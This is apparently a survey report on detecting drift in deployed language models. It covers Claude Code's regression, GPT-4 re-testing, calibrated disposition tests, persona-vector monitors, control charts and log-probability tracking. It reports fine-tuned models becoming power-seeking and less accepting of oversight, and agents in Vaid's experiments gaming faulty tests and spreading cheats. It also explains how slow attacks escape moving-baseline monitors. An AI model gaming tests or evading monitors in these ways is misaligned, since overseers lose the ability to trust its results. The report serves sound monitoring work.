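Anthropic also said that more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that instructions written for one model would apply only to that model. It planned to improve its automated code review as well. When engineers gave the reviewer the faulty code and the related repositories, it found the caching bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6.

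### What users said the postmortem left out

The postmortem's most serious omission is adaptive thinking, a feature introduced in early February that lets Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason on each turn. Laurenzo's data show behaviour changing in February, before the first of the three faults. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Cherny examined sessions from a user who was already on high effort and found that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts. He said Anthropic was investigating. One forum commenter also recalled reports of worse results in other companies' coding tools, which faults in Claude Code could not explain. These reports are anecdotal, but together with the February data they suggest that the three faults may not fully explain the decline.

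Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had cut quality to save money. Anthropic denied ever degrading its models intentionally, though it told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). Other users wanted refunds, since the company had only reset everyone's usage limits.

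Reddit users quoted by InfoQ pointed out that Claude Code sometimes hands parts of a task to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and shows this only in its detailed logs. A person using Claude Code directly may notice poor work and correct it, but an automated pipeline can carry the error through several more steps before anyone notices.

Several people asked simply for a notice whenever the system prompt changes. One wrote that it felt deceptive to publish benchmark results under one prompt and then serve customers another. With a dated notice, customers would know when to rerun their own tests and which days to compare, though not whether the change was harmful.

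## Repeating the same questions, from ChatGPT in 2023 to a calibrated test in 2026

Anyone who can query a model can look for drift by asking it the same questions again later. The method needs no access to weights or logs, so researchers outside the AI companies have relied on it since 2023. They have easily found differences in the answers, but have had much more trouble working out what those differences mean.

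### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison. It put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered through its API.

| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 500 | 97.6% → 2.4% | 7.4% → 86.8% |
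| Directly answers a sensitive question | 100 | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
| Writes code that passes the tests exactly as delivered | 50 | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |

Both models improved by about two percentage points on a fourth task, a set of 467 visual puzzles. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting a rise from 2% to 8% takes about 200 questions per version, so the increase in how often GPT-3.5 answered sensitive questions may be partly due to chance. GPT-4's drop in accuracy on prime numbers was far too large to be due to chance. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

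Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found the simpler explanation that GPT-4 had changed its usual answer and had probably never been good at the task. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. When they ran the same test on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. A system that always answers "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, but both score 50% on an even mixture. In March, GPT-4 often listed the divisors it should try, then gave an answer without trying them.

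The coding result had a similar flaw. The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only, and the automatic grader rejected the result. Chen and colleagues later removed the extra text and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June, so its code had improved even though it followed the formatting instruction less well.

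Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but that the data did not show a loss of capability. They were right, but the change still mattered, because a program that passed GPT-4's output straight to a compiler would have broken in June even if the code GPT-4 wrote was correct.

### The revised study

Chen and colleagues responded within weeks by adding 500 composite numbers and several new tests. One test was to count the "happy numbers" in a given range. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) With an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without the instruction, it was 27% and 32%. The instruction helped greatly in March but hardly at all in June, when GPT-4 often didn't follow it. On the original prime questions, the average response shrank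 from 821 characters to 4.

The revision also added a check for run-to-run variation. The researchers gave both the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 the same 1,506 survey questions, and ran each version twice. The March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions and the June version to 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than an unchanged model would produce.

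GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell only from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average score. A hospital that had checked the March answers one by one would have had to check them again.

Comparing answers from two dates can show that something changed but not when. *ChatLog* (2023) addressed this by recording ChatGPT's answers to 1,000 questions every day from 5 March 2023, and to a larger set every month.

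### The same model name, two months apart

The 2023 comparison used dated versions, so customers could at least tell which one they were using. Some model names, such as gpt-5-chat-latest, carry no date. OpenAI offered developers an endpoint under that name (an address through which a provider serves a named model to other programs), which was meant to match the model in ChatGPT. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the endpoint's behaviour in mid-August and early October 2025.

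The test used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, mania or pseudoscience. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as referring the user to outside help. In August the endpoint produced roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October it produced more helpful behaviour than harmful, by a similar factor.

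Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the August results came from an earlier benchmark run, so differences in set-up could have contributed to the change in GPT-5. But GPT-4o scored about the same in both periods, and a change in the grader or the simulated user would probably have affected both models. GPT-5 improved, but a customer who had reviewed it in August would have been relying on outdated results.

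Testing a model through an API may not reveal how it behaves in the app either. In 56 conversations split between the API and ChatGPT's website, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, with more harmful behaviour on the website. A baseline from one is therefore a poor reference for the other, even when the company describes the models as the same.

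### Regression tests across Claude versions

Companies that build on a hosted model have the narrower concern of whether an update breaks their product. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that each company write down what it requires of the model, group its test questions by type of risk, and review any update that scores below a threshold in any group. They tried this with 25 coding prompts on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, running each prompt three to five times.

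Login and database functions stayed fairly stable, but tasks that required data in a strict format did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra layers, and Haiku 4.5 raised the wrong type of error. These failures could stop a program that reads the output automatically, but an average over all 25 prompts would have hidden them.

One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure. The evidence for this is weak, because an unchanged model that passes a test 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

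The same problem affects the thresholds, which the researchers set by intuition. One of their examples requires 100% of answers to be formatted correctly. A model that formats 99% of its answers correctly would fail in 63% of trials with 100 answers, even if nobody had changed the model. A company might still want such a strict rule for billing data, but it should not treat every failure as evidence of an update.

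Abbas and colleagues recommend running both the old questions and a fresh sample at each update, because a fixed set misses new kinds of requests.

### How Kaplan calibrated a test

In October 2026 Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, published *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He tests a set of questions the way a technician tests a laboratory scale before using it, by weighing the same object twice, weighing an object of known mass and working out the smallest difference the scale can detect. Kaplan ran equivalent checks with two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no separate reasoning phase.

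The basic unit is a "stem", one question designed to reveal a particular tendency. Another model wrote six paraphrases of each stem. Because answers to paraphrases tend to agree, the statistics treat the stem as the independent unit. Kaplan arranged the questions in three batteries:

- **Self-interest:** whether the model declines money, access or autonomy that its task doesn't require (30 stems, 180 paraphrases).
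- **Oversight:** whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it (30 stems, 180 paraphrases).
- **Harmful requests:** whether it refuses them (35 single questions from an existing benchmark).

An AI judge sorted each reply into one of several categories, only one of which counted as aligned. On self-interest, for example, a hedged answer counted as not aligned.

In the null test that followed, each version of each model answered every question twice. Nothing had changed between the two samples, so the true difference was zero. Across 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, and a typical individual difference was about 3 points. Two of the 40 looked statistically significant, as expected at a 5% false alarm rate.

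To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models, which means he briefly trained them further. Earlier research had found that training a model on narrowly harmful material can make it behave worse on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Kaplan used 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He compared each result with the 0% version rather than the original model, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. Even training on only correct medical advice lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. This finding was exploratory, but it suggests that businesses could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests by customising it with their own harmless data.

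Kaplan also measured how much of the noise came from the judge. The judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same 600 replies again. In the self-interest comparisons, it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and randomness in the models' own answers accounted for most of the rest. A team with a similar judge should therefore spend its money on more questions rather than a better judge.

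These measurements give the smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time. For Qwen with reasoning on, it was about 3 points on self-interest. Llama, and Qwen with reasoning off, gave more varied answers, so the smallest detectable shift was larger, between 6.5 and 11 points. For the harmful-request battery, which had only 35 questions, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving any of these figures requires four times as many stems.

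When the test finds no drift, it reports a bound on the change, which is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For Qwen with reasoning on, the bound on the difference in self-interest score between the versions trained on 75% and 0% harmful data was 2.9 points. For Llama after training on correct advice, the bound was 8.6 points. Both comparisons found "no significant change", but the second could have missed a fairly large one.

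A customer could run much of this procedure on a hosted model. However, Kaplan found that an unmodified model's score could differ by up to about 3 points between servers, so two samples taken minutes apart may understate a commercial service's normal variation. Spreading the null test over several days would be safer.

### Drift that appears when reasoning is switched off

The main result concerns Qwen's reasoning. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, relative to the version trained on correct advice. It also gives a reading of the model's internal state, as a percentage of the shift at 100% harmful data.

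| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, internal reading for power-seeking | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training data was harmful, but the same weights with reasoning off behaved steadily differently as the harmful share rose. On medical questions that were not in the training data, the version trained on 75% harmful data gave harmful advice in 2% of answers with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

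In a separate run at 75%, allowing only 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the self-interest shift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots also seemed to remove some of the shift, though that result is less certain. The written reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so there was little sign that the model planned something bad and then concealed it.

Kaplan offers several possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Finally, reasoning made every version more aligned, which left less room near the top of the scale for differences to show, though this can't account for a 30-point gap.

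A test with reasoning on suits a deployment that always uses full reasoning, but it can miss drift that appears when someone changes the setting. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026 to reduce waiting, and many operators make similar changes to save money. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's change exposed hidden drift in Claude, but Kaplan's results are a good reason to test a model at every reasoning setting that customers can choose.

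Qwen also showed a simple warning sign that could be detected without a judge. The original model almost never used up its token limit before answering. After fine-tuning on correct advice, it did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40%. Counting unfinished answers takes almost no work and can show that a reasoning model has changed, but it is a poor guide to whether the change is harmful.

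### Reading traits inside the model

The internal readings come from a different method, which examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a common version that produces a persona vector. Researchers average the activations for responses that show a trait, do the same for responses that do not, and subtract one average from the other. The resulting vector is a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds roughly to the trait.

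Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven such directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait they write five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it, and combine each prompt with 30 questions. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations for the two groups, the direction is

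d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

where the denominator scales its length to 1. During later training, they regularly run 115 neutral prompts through the model and calculate

shift = (h_now − h_start) · d

which measures how far the average activation has moved along that direction. This gives seven numbers at each checkpoint. A statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs, converts them into a predicted rate of misaligned answers and raises an alarm above 6%.

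On three unfamiliar datasets, the monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%). The choice of traits mattered, since a monitor using seven unrelated trait directions, such as humour and formality, missed 37% of the dangerous checkpoints. But the original monitor gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before the model's answers crossed the danger line in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. Its advantage is that it takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint, so a team can save full behavioural tests for the ones it flags.

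The monitor may also need recalibration for a new model. Nghiem and colleagues applied it unchanged to two larger models. It worked well on Phi-4 but missed every dangerous checkpoint on a larger Qwen model. Recalibration reduced that miss rate to 16%. A monitor calibrated on a normal model also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not fix that.

A large internal shift is not necessarily harmful. In Kaplan's experiments, training Qwen on correct medical advice moved its power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content did afterwards, but did not make its behaviour more self-interested. Nghiem and colleagues had more success by using all seven readings together. Their monitor distinguished training on dangerous advice about extreme sports from training on harmless advice, even though the harmless advice moved one model's readings 72% as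 far as the dangerous advice did.

Only people who can run the model's weights themselves can use either form of internal monitoring. This includes the developer and anyone with an open model, but not customers or outside auditors who use a closed model through an API. Kaplan's results suggest that outsiders can recover some of the same information by testing with reasoning off, if the service allows it.

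### What the calibration leaves uncertain

The figures from Kaplan's test should not be applied to commercial systems. He tested two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and caused the drift himself, mostly with a single kind of bad advice. A provider's update may change many things at once, each by a smaller amount. Reasoning might suppress drift more or less strongly in a larger model, but there is little evidence either way.

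Two AI judges also rated his questions about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This suggests that recognisable tests can still detect accidental drift, but it is much weaker evidence that they would work on a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) and behaves better because of it.

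A single overall score can hide a large change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behaviour after harmful training. The overall aligned rate fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points.

Testing the dimensions separately would have revealed this, though it raises the risk of a false alarm, as testing slices of traffic does. Picking the dimension with the largest shift also tends to exaggerate the shift, since chance may have contributed to it. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the two dimensions that had moved most and tested them again. Self-interest had still clearly fallen, but by 12 points instead of 18.

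## Alarm rules for data that arrive every day

If a team runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%, assuming the results are independent. Lowering the daily rate to 0.17% brings the chance for the month back to 5%. But monitoring seldom stops after a month, and any fixed daily risk eventually produces a false alarm. Engineers who monitor factory processes therefore judge an alarm rule by the average time between false alarms and the average delay in detecting a change of a given size.

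### Control charts and cumulative sums

The oldest alarm rule is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Labs in the 1920s. Suppose a team sends a system 200 prompts a day, and each prompt independently has a 5% chance of failing. The expected daily count is 10 failures, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1. The usual chart raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations from the mean, which here means 20 or more failures, or none.

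Now suppose an update raises the average to 13 failures a day, a shift of about one standard deviation. A day with 13 failures would have been unremarkable before the update, so the chart raises no alarm until there is an unusually bad day. It also doesn't use the counts from earlier days, even if nearly all of them were slightly worse than normal.

The cumulative sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up those small excesses:

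S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the day's count and k is a reference value between the old mean and the new one, in this case 11.5. If the sum starts at 0 and the next five days bring 9, 14, 12, 16 and 10 failures, it goes to 0, 2.5, 3, 7.5 and 6. Before any change, the sum loses 1.5 on an average day and stays near zero. Without the floor at zero, months of good days would build up a negative total that a real change would first have to cancel. After the mean rises to 13, the sum gains 1.5 a day on average. If the alarm threshold h is five standard deviations, or 15.4, the sum takes about 10 days to reach it.

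*Statistical Process Control*, a university course (Bourazas, 2026), explains the choice of k. For normally distributed data, setting k halfway between the old and new means detects that shift fastest on average, among all rules with the same average time between false alarms. The exact formula for counts out of 200 gives 11.44, so 11.5 is close enough.

*Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, compares the two rules for shifts of different sizes. The table applies the guide's figures to the example.

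| Average failures per day | Shift in standard deviations | Days to alarm, three-sigma chart | Days to alarm, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 11.5 | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 13 | 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 16 | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The first row shows how often each rule raises a false alarm, which is about once a year for the chart and once every 15 months for the cumulative sum. A team that tracks 20 independent measures this way would investigate a false alarm about every three weeks under either rule.

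These figures assume a normal curve and count alarms in both directions. Failure counts are skewed towards high values, so the chart is faster than the table shows. By an exact calculation, a chart that raises an alarm at 20 or more failures gives a false alarm every 375 days and takes 27 days, rather than 44, to detect the rise to 13. With a rough correction for the same skew, the cumulative sum still detects the rise in 10 to 11 days and gives a false alarm about every 600 days if the team looks only for increases. The cumulative sum is still better on both measures, but it is about two and a half times as fast rather than four times.

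The chart detects large shifts faster than the cumulative sum does, so many teams run both rules and accept a few more false alarms. The cumulative sum also gives an estimate of when the change began, which is the day after the sum was last at zero. A team can compare that date with its release record.

The standard deviation should come from the system's own record whenever possible. If the same 200 prompts are used every day and eight of them nearly always fail, only the other 192 contribute much variation. The standard deviation is then about 1.4 instead of the 3.1 given by the textbook formula, and a chart built on that formula would react far too slowly.

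### Scores that can be read at any time

Both rules are certain to raise a false alarm eventually. A regulator who would suspend a product after one alarm may want a stronger guarantee, such as at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often anyone checks the results.

A betting score can provide this. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets, prompt by prompt, that the failure rate has risen from 5% to 6.5%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.065/0.05 = 1.3, and each success multiplies it by 0.935/0.95 ≈ 0.984. If the failure rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

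0.05 × (0.065/0.05) + 0.95 × (0.935/0.95) = 0.065 + 0.935 = 1

so the gambler can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality says that such a score has a chance of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. For α = 5%, the alarm is therefore at 20. If the score could reach 20 more often than one time in 20, the gambler could stop there each time and make an average profit from fair bets, which is impossible.

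At 200 prompts a day, the score takes about seven days to reach 20 if the failure rate is 6.5% from the start. But the score shrinks while nothing has changed, typically to around six millionths after 30 days, so a change on the 31st day would take about 35 days to detect.

The cumulative sum is closely related to this score. Bourazas shows that the general form of the cumulative sum adds up the logarithms of the same kind of multiplier and resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative. The reset avoids the long delay but removes the lifetime guarantee. A betting score therefore suits a comparison with a clear starting point, such as the release of a new version, while a cumulative sum is better when a change could come at any time.

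### A betting test for toxicity and translation

The gambler in this example knew which failure rate to bet on. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) instead uses a small neural network that learns where to bet.

The test sends each prompt to both the baseline model and the current one, and an automatic grader gives each response a score between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The network φ looks for a pattern that separates the two models' scores. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's score, each prompt multiplies the gambler's money by

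(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

Each bet uses a network trained only on earlier batches of prompts, which keeps the bets fair. If the two models' scores follow the same distribution, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the money can't be expected to grow.

The tolerance ε is the amount of change the user is willing to ignore. With ε = 0, any detectable difference counts. Richter and colleagues measure change by the largest average gap, φ(b) minus φ(b′), that any permitted network could find. If that gap is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never more than 1.

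They first tested the strict version on Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To create changed versions, they trained each model on 50,000 unsafe responses and saved ten checkpoints along the way. With up to 2,000 prompts per test and a 5% false alarm limit, the test detected even the Llama checkpoints closest to the original nearly 80% of the time. It needed fewer prompts to detect checkpoints that had changed more.

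To show why the guarantee matters, the researchers compared two sets of responses from one unchanged model. They checked for a difference after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000, using both their own test and the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Across the three models, their test raised 1 false alarm in 72 runs and the standard test raised 4. The result is in the expected direction, but the numbers are too small to show how much worse the standard test is. Each check also reuses most of the data from earlier checks, so the false alarm rate rises more slowly than in the example of 30 independent days.

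The tolerance is harder to choose than the false alarm limit. For toxicity, Richter and colleagues set the lowest tolerance at about 0.004, the difference between Llama 3 at its usual sampling settings and at different ones. They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code. All five versions became more toxic, and at this tolerance the test detected every one in all 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts each. One version was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. When the researchers raised the tolerance towards a model's true distance from the original, the detection rate fell, as it should.

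In the translation experiments, the tolerance was the gap between Llama 3's results with a plain prompt and with a prompt that included worked examples. This gap was small for the 8-billion-parameter model. When the researchers replaced that model with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, the test detected the change in nearly every run after only 100 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 benefited much more from worked examples, so its tolerance was about eight times as large. When Aya-23-35B replaced it, the test found no significant change, although the average translation score was 55% higher (0.123 compared with 0.079). The test worked as designed, but most users would consider an improvement of that size a change.

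A tolerance expressed as a gap between neural network outputs is also hard to interpret for someone used to failure rates. Richter and colleagues found that for some models the estimated gap kept growing as they gave the network more data, so the distance between the same two models can depend on how much data is used. A practical solution is to run the test on several pairs of models whose differences the team has already judged acceptable or unacceptable, and set the tolerance ε between the gaps for the two groups.

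The test also needs a reliable grader and responses from the old model, so a customer should save plenty of those responses before the provider retires that version. The researchers note that the test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger.

### Moving baselines and slow drift

A baseline can be fixed or updated as new data arrive. When users and tasks change, a fixed baseline keeps triggering alarms about harmless changes. Updating the baseline reduces these false alarms, but it can also make a fault part of what counts as normal, so that the fault no longer triggers an alarm.

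Suppose the team in the earlier example compares each day with the average of the previous 30 days, and failures rise by 0.1 a day. That average lags by about 15 days, so the system always appears about 1.5 failures worse than its baseline, or half a standard deviation. By the table's figures, the three-sigma chart would raise an alarm about every 155 days instead of every 370, while daily failures would double in 100 days. With a baseline fixed at 10, the cumulative sum would raise an alarm after roughly a month.

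Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in groups of AI agents that learn from one another. They simulated five agents running on GPT-4o mini, each with a database of remembered answers. The correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed from time to time, so the agents had to ask each other for updates. At each step, the researchers compared the agents' answers, reduced the group's state to one number and plotted it on a control chart.

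With a baseline fixed at steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms because the agents were learning, as intended. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, it raised few alarms. The researchers then made one agent turn hostile at step 400 and answer other agents' questions with a planted phrase up to 75% of the time. The moving-baseline chart clearly showed the change when the hostile agent reached that rate within 10 steps. When the increase took 800 steps, the control limits shifted with the group's behaviour and the chart raised few alarms, even though the honest agents' accuracy fell and settled at a lower level.

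Helm and colleagues also prove that a rule with a moving baseline has only a limited time to detect a lasting shift. If a shift of size δ begins today and the baseline window covers w days, then after t days a fraction t/w of the window comes from the changed system, and the gap between new data and the baseline has shrunk to (1 − t/w)δ. After w days the gap is zero, and the rule raises alarms only at its ordinary false alarm rate. A cumulative sum with a moving baseline has the same weakness, though it keeps the evidence it collected before the gap closed.

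The researchers conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow attacker. Their proofs assume that readings are independent and steady while nothing is wrong, which they acknowledge isn't true in practice or in their own simulation. The conjecture also concerns an attacker who plans to stay hidden, whereas accidental drift would stay below the limits only by chance.

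Larger simulations used simple rules in place of the language model. In one configuration, 100 hostile agents among 100,000 spread the planted phrase to 57% of the others, but the moving baseline raised no more alarms than in a clean network. An alarm rule that tracks a single number for the whole population can therefore miss a phrase that has spread to more than half of it.

Much of the conflict disappears for questions whose correct answers never change. Forty of the 50 questions in the small simulation were of this kind, so a fall in accuracy on them could not be legitimate learning. A team can keep a fixed baseline for such questions and use a moving one for live traffic. People should decide on any update to the fixed baseline after reading some of the new responses.

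### When one failure causes another

All the false alarm figures so far assume that one day's result doesn't affect the next. Bourazas shows that a cumulative sum designed to average 200 days between false alarms averages only 38 if half of each day's deviation from the mean carries over to the next day. In an AI system, a stale search index or an overloaded server could create this dependence by causing failures for several days in a row. The standard remedy is to predict each day's result from the previous ones and apply the alarm rule to the prediction errors.

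Failures can also spread between agents on the same day. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report a task they couldn't complete. Working alone, 7% of agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated to pass the faulty test. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

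Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing in the record marked any submission as accepted. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% at the end.

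Agents with cheating neighbours may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the gap between 44% and 2% alone does not prove that agents copied each other. The smaller experiments are stronger evidence, because Vaid changed only what the record contained. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested outside the networks, never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

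An ordinary control chart gives too many false alarms when failures spread between agents. Suppose the 200 daily tasks in the earlier example come from ten teams of 20 agents, and the correlation between two results from the same team is 0.1. The variance of the daily count is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 5.2. An alarm set at 20 failures would go off by chance about once a month instead of once a year. The monitoring staff could correct this by estimating the variation from team totals rather than individual results, but they would then need more data to detect the same change.

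The baseline also has to come from agents working in the same arrangement as the deployed ones. A test of single agents would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, not the 94%. The wording of the instructions also affects the rate. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing another agent do it. An operator could easily add such a sentence without thinking to test its effect.

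Counting failed attempts also helps. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. A monitor that counted only accepted cheats would have shown almost nothing wrong while the behaviour was spreading.

The models' weights stayed the same in all these experiments, and in the networks the instructions did too. The code that each agent could see, which is part of its input, changed. If drift is defined as a change in Q(r|x), no individual agent had drifted, though the network as a whole behaved differently. Xie recommends looking for changes in a score given everything that came before it. In Vaid's networks, that would mean comparing agents that had seen the same number of cheats. If 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour usually cheat and the figure rises to 60%, the agents have become easier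 to influence. If the figure stays at 44% while total cheating rises, the increase comes from cheating spreading between agents, and the team should look for the first cheat and for whatever lets other agents see it.

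## Checking 189 model endpoints every hour

An alarm rule needs a steady supply of data, and outsiders have to pay for every request. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a check that costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint. They used it to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months.

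### One letter in, one token out

For each token they generate, some services return the log probabilities that the model gave to the most likely candidates, usually the top 5 to 20. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token and records this list. The choice of prompt hardly matters, because fine-tuning or compressing a model usually changes weights throughout it, which affects its responses to unrelated prompts too. In tests, prompts of up to 33 tokens did only about one percentage point better than "x".

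Log probabilities vary even when the model is unchanged. The random choice of a token plays no part in this, since the model computes the probabilities before that step. But the size of the server's batch affects rounding, as Horace He showed, and successive requests may go to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, each token's log probability fluctuated around a steady average. The method therefore compares averages over two periods:

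S = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

Here a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i before and after, and n is the number of different tokens seen. A token missing from one response's list gets the lowest value on that list, because its true value can't be higher.

Take a made-up case with three tokens and four responses in each period:

| Token | Average before | Average after | Difference |
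|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 (61%) | −0.60 (55%) | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.60 (20%) | −1.40 (25%) | 0.20 |
| "The" | −2.30 (10%) | −2.36 (9%) | 0.06 |

The distance S is 0.36 / 3 = 0.12. A permutation test then calculates how often chance would produce a distance that large. If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the tester pools the eight responses and splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. If single responses stay within about 0.02 of their period's average, swapping one response from each period cuts the distance to about 0.06, and only the true split and its mirror image reach 0.12. The p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%, which counts as a change at the usual 5% level.

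Someone who saw only the chosen tokens would need far more data. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting the fall in the probability of "Hello" from 61% to 55% takes about 1,140 requests per period.

### How small a change it can detect

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 slightly altered variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants had 1 to 512 steps of extra training on ordinary chat conversations, while others had weights deleted or random noise added. Each test compared ten responses per prompt from the original with ten from a variant.

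The table gives the AUC, the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | Data compared | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities after "x" | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Benchmark questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
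| Model Equality Testing | Text written in response to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap so much that log probability tracking may be no more accurate than the benchmark questions, but it is about 2,400 times cheaper. The costs are based on one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so collecting ten responses takes ten hours.

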